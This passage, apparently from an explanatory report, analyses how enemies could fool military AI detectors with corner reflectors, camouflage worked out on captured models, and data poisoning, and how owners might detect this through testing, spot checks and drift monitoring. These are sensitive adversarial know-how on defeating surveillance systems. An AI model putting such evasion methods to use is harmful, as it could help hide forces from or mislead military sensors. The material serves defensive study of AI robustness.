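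Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find and name ten types of military vehicle in such pictures. They then simulated a corner reflector on each vehicle. A corner reflector consists of three metal plates that meet at right angles and send radar pulses straight back to the sender. One only a foot wide can appear as bright as a much larger object, and reflectors are cheap and easy to carry. The researchers measured the results by mean average precision, here as a percentage:

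| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| A reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32% |
| The same, after retraining | 56% |

Retraining on pictures with reflectors recovered 24 of the 25 points, because the vehicle's own echoes were still in the picture and the detector learned to use them despite the bright spot. Reflectors also carried a risk for the enemy, since an unexplained bright spot might prompt the detector's owner to send an aircraft with a camera.

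The test conditions favoured retraining. All the reflectors were simulated, and the 56 per cent is for reflectors in the central position that the detector had just been trained on. An enemy who noticed the change could move the reflector, add a second one or use a bigger one. The researchers did not test larger reflectors but expected that a big enough one, or several together, would hide the vehicle completely. Retraining would not help then, because the picture would no longer contain the vehicle's echoes. An enemy with suitable transmitters could also insert false echoes anywhere in the picture, which would fool human analysts too.

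### Why the next model may have the same fault

Once an owner has examples of a particular trick, he can usually train the model to cope with it. Zhang and colleagues go further, arguing that an attack works only once if the owner discovers it. They say nobody will keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the other side can detect each version within a few days. That seems right for patterns that large, but it is less convincing for nets, reflectors and sheets of printed plastic, which soldiers can change in an afternoon.

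Retraining also treats each trick as a separate problem. The new model usually has the same architecture as the old one and learns from the same pictures, with some new ones added. Engineers in a hurry may adjust the old weights instead of training from scratch, which leaves the two models even more alike. An enemy with the previous model is probably at least as well placed as the RAND attacker who lacked only the weights, and lacking them hardly hindered that attacker.

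If the captor knows that the owner has seen his reflectors, he can also imitate the owner's update. He can add pictures of reflectors to his training data, retrain his captured copy and then look for a trick that still works.

Frequent updates would still hinder the enemy. Suppose he needs 30 days to recover a drone, study its model and repaint his vehicles. If the owner replaces the model every 180 days, the paint works for up to 150 days. If the owner replaces it every 20 days, the paint is out of date before it is ready. But if 60 per cent of the enemy's patterns also fool the next model, and surviving one update makes a pattern no more likely to survive another, about 22 per cent would still work after three updates. The share would probably be higher, because a pattern that has survived one update is likely to exploit something that all the models share.

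Before sending out the new model, the owner can use the old weights to prepare attacks, as the enemy would, and count how many still succeed against the replacement. If most of them do, the update has removed little of the danger, and he may need different training pictures, a different architecture or another sensor, which would take longer than six days. The test should also include attacks prepared on other models, since those often worked in Wang and colleagues' tests of purifiers.

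An army in a hurry may be tempted to skip such checks. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon's AI strategy created a board that can waive some testing requirements and called for the newest commercial models to enter use within 30 days of release. The strategy's deadline applies to general-purpose models, but the pressure to replace a mine detector quickly is the same. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends that the US Air Force do more testing, and that testers attack the AI component itself as well as run the usual cybersecurity tests.

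Quickly retraining a detector on last week's pictures of the front also gives the enemy some control over what it learns. The enemy might paint the same odd pattern on real trucks for a month, wait for analysts to label them, then put the pattern on sheds to draw fire. Researchers call this data poisoning. The owner's best protection is to have people examine new pictures before the detector trains on them, which again slows the update.

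### How would the owner notice?

The time it takes to notice a failure is the hardest to shorten, especially when the enemy is hiding things. In the scenario Zhang and colleagues imagine, people have time to look at only a small share of the pictures, and they check those where the detector found something. They will soon discover a decoy and can use it as a training example, but they will probably never open a picture in which the detector missed a truck.

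Spot checks can find some of these pictures. Suppose an analyst looks at one in every 200 pictures that the detector has marked as empty, and the enemy's camouflaged trucks appear in ten of those pictures a day. He has about a 5 per cent chance each day of opening at least one picture with trucks in it, so it will take him about 20 days on average to open the first. If the trucks appear in only one picture a day, it will take about 200 days.

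Even then, he knows only that the detector missed a truck, and detectors miss trucks even when no enemy is trying to fool them. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, explains that existing mine detectors do badly in coastal waters because engineers designed them for uniform seabeds with little marine life. Rain, dust and a change of season can cause similar problems on land. An officer who sees the detector getting worse can plausibly blame the conditions, much as the German navy's investigators could blame radar and direction finding instead of a compromised cipher.

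The number of known cases greatly affects how reliably an analyst can tell that a detector is being deceived. Suppose a detector normally misses 20 per cent of trucks, and the enemy's camouflage raises this to 40 per cent. An analyst who knows about ten trucks might raise the alarm if the detector has missed at least four. He would catch the deception about 62 per cent of the time, but would also raise a false alarm about 12 per cent of the time. If he knows about 100 trucks and sets the limit at 30 misses, he would catch it more than 98 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm about 1 per cent of the time. But he has to learn about the trucks from a source other than the detector, perhaps a scout, a radio intercept or a second sensor.

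Software can look for changes in the images without knowing where the trucks are. Fiddler AI, one of the companies in Project AMMO, compares the model's internal descriptions of new images with earlier ones and flags any drift. This should help an owner notice that conditions have changed, but an unfamiliar seabed can trigger the alert as easily as an enemy can, and a subtle attack may not trigger it. RAND's researchers plotted their altered voice recordings by the main ways they differed. Recordings with static, lower volume or a lower sampling rate formed clearly separate groups, but the adversarial examples were much harder to tell from the originals.

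RAND also suggests running several models on the same scene at different magnifications and sending any disagreement to a person. A printed pattern is unlikely to fool the models at every magnification. But models also disagree when nobody is trying to deceive them. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Zhang and colleagues recount that the car's software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, and that two of the car's three types of sensor failed to identify her correctly.

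Researchers know little about how to tell the two causes apart in battle. SABER, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA, is meant to study attacks on battlefield AI. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025), much of the work on robustness has concerned natural changes in conditions, while researchers have usually tested deliberate attacks in fairly clean, controlled settings. Zhang and colleagues advise the Defense Department to fund support teams that can investigate quickly when a model starts to fail.

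Such a team could run a comparison that the German navy never managed with Enigma. It could drive its own trucks, without camouflage, through similar country in the same weather and count how often the detector missed them. If the detector missed 20 per cent of those and 40 per cent of the enemy's, bad weather would not explain the difference. The enemy's trucks might be a different shape, so the team would ideally use captured ones. Even then, the team would not know whether the enemy had calculated a camouflage pattern from a stolen model or hung up better nets, and it might need to recover one of the trucks to find out.
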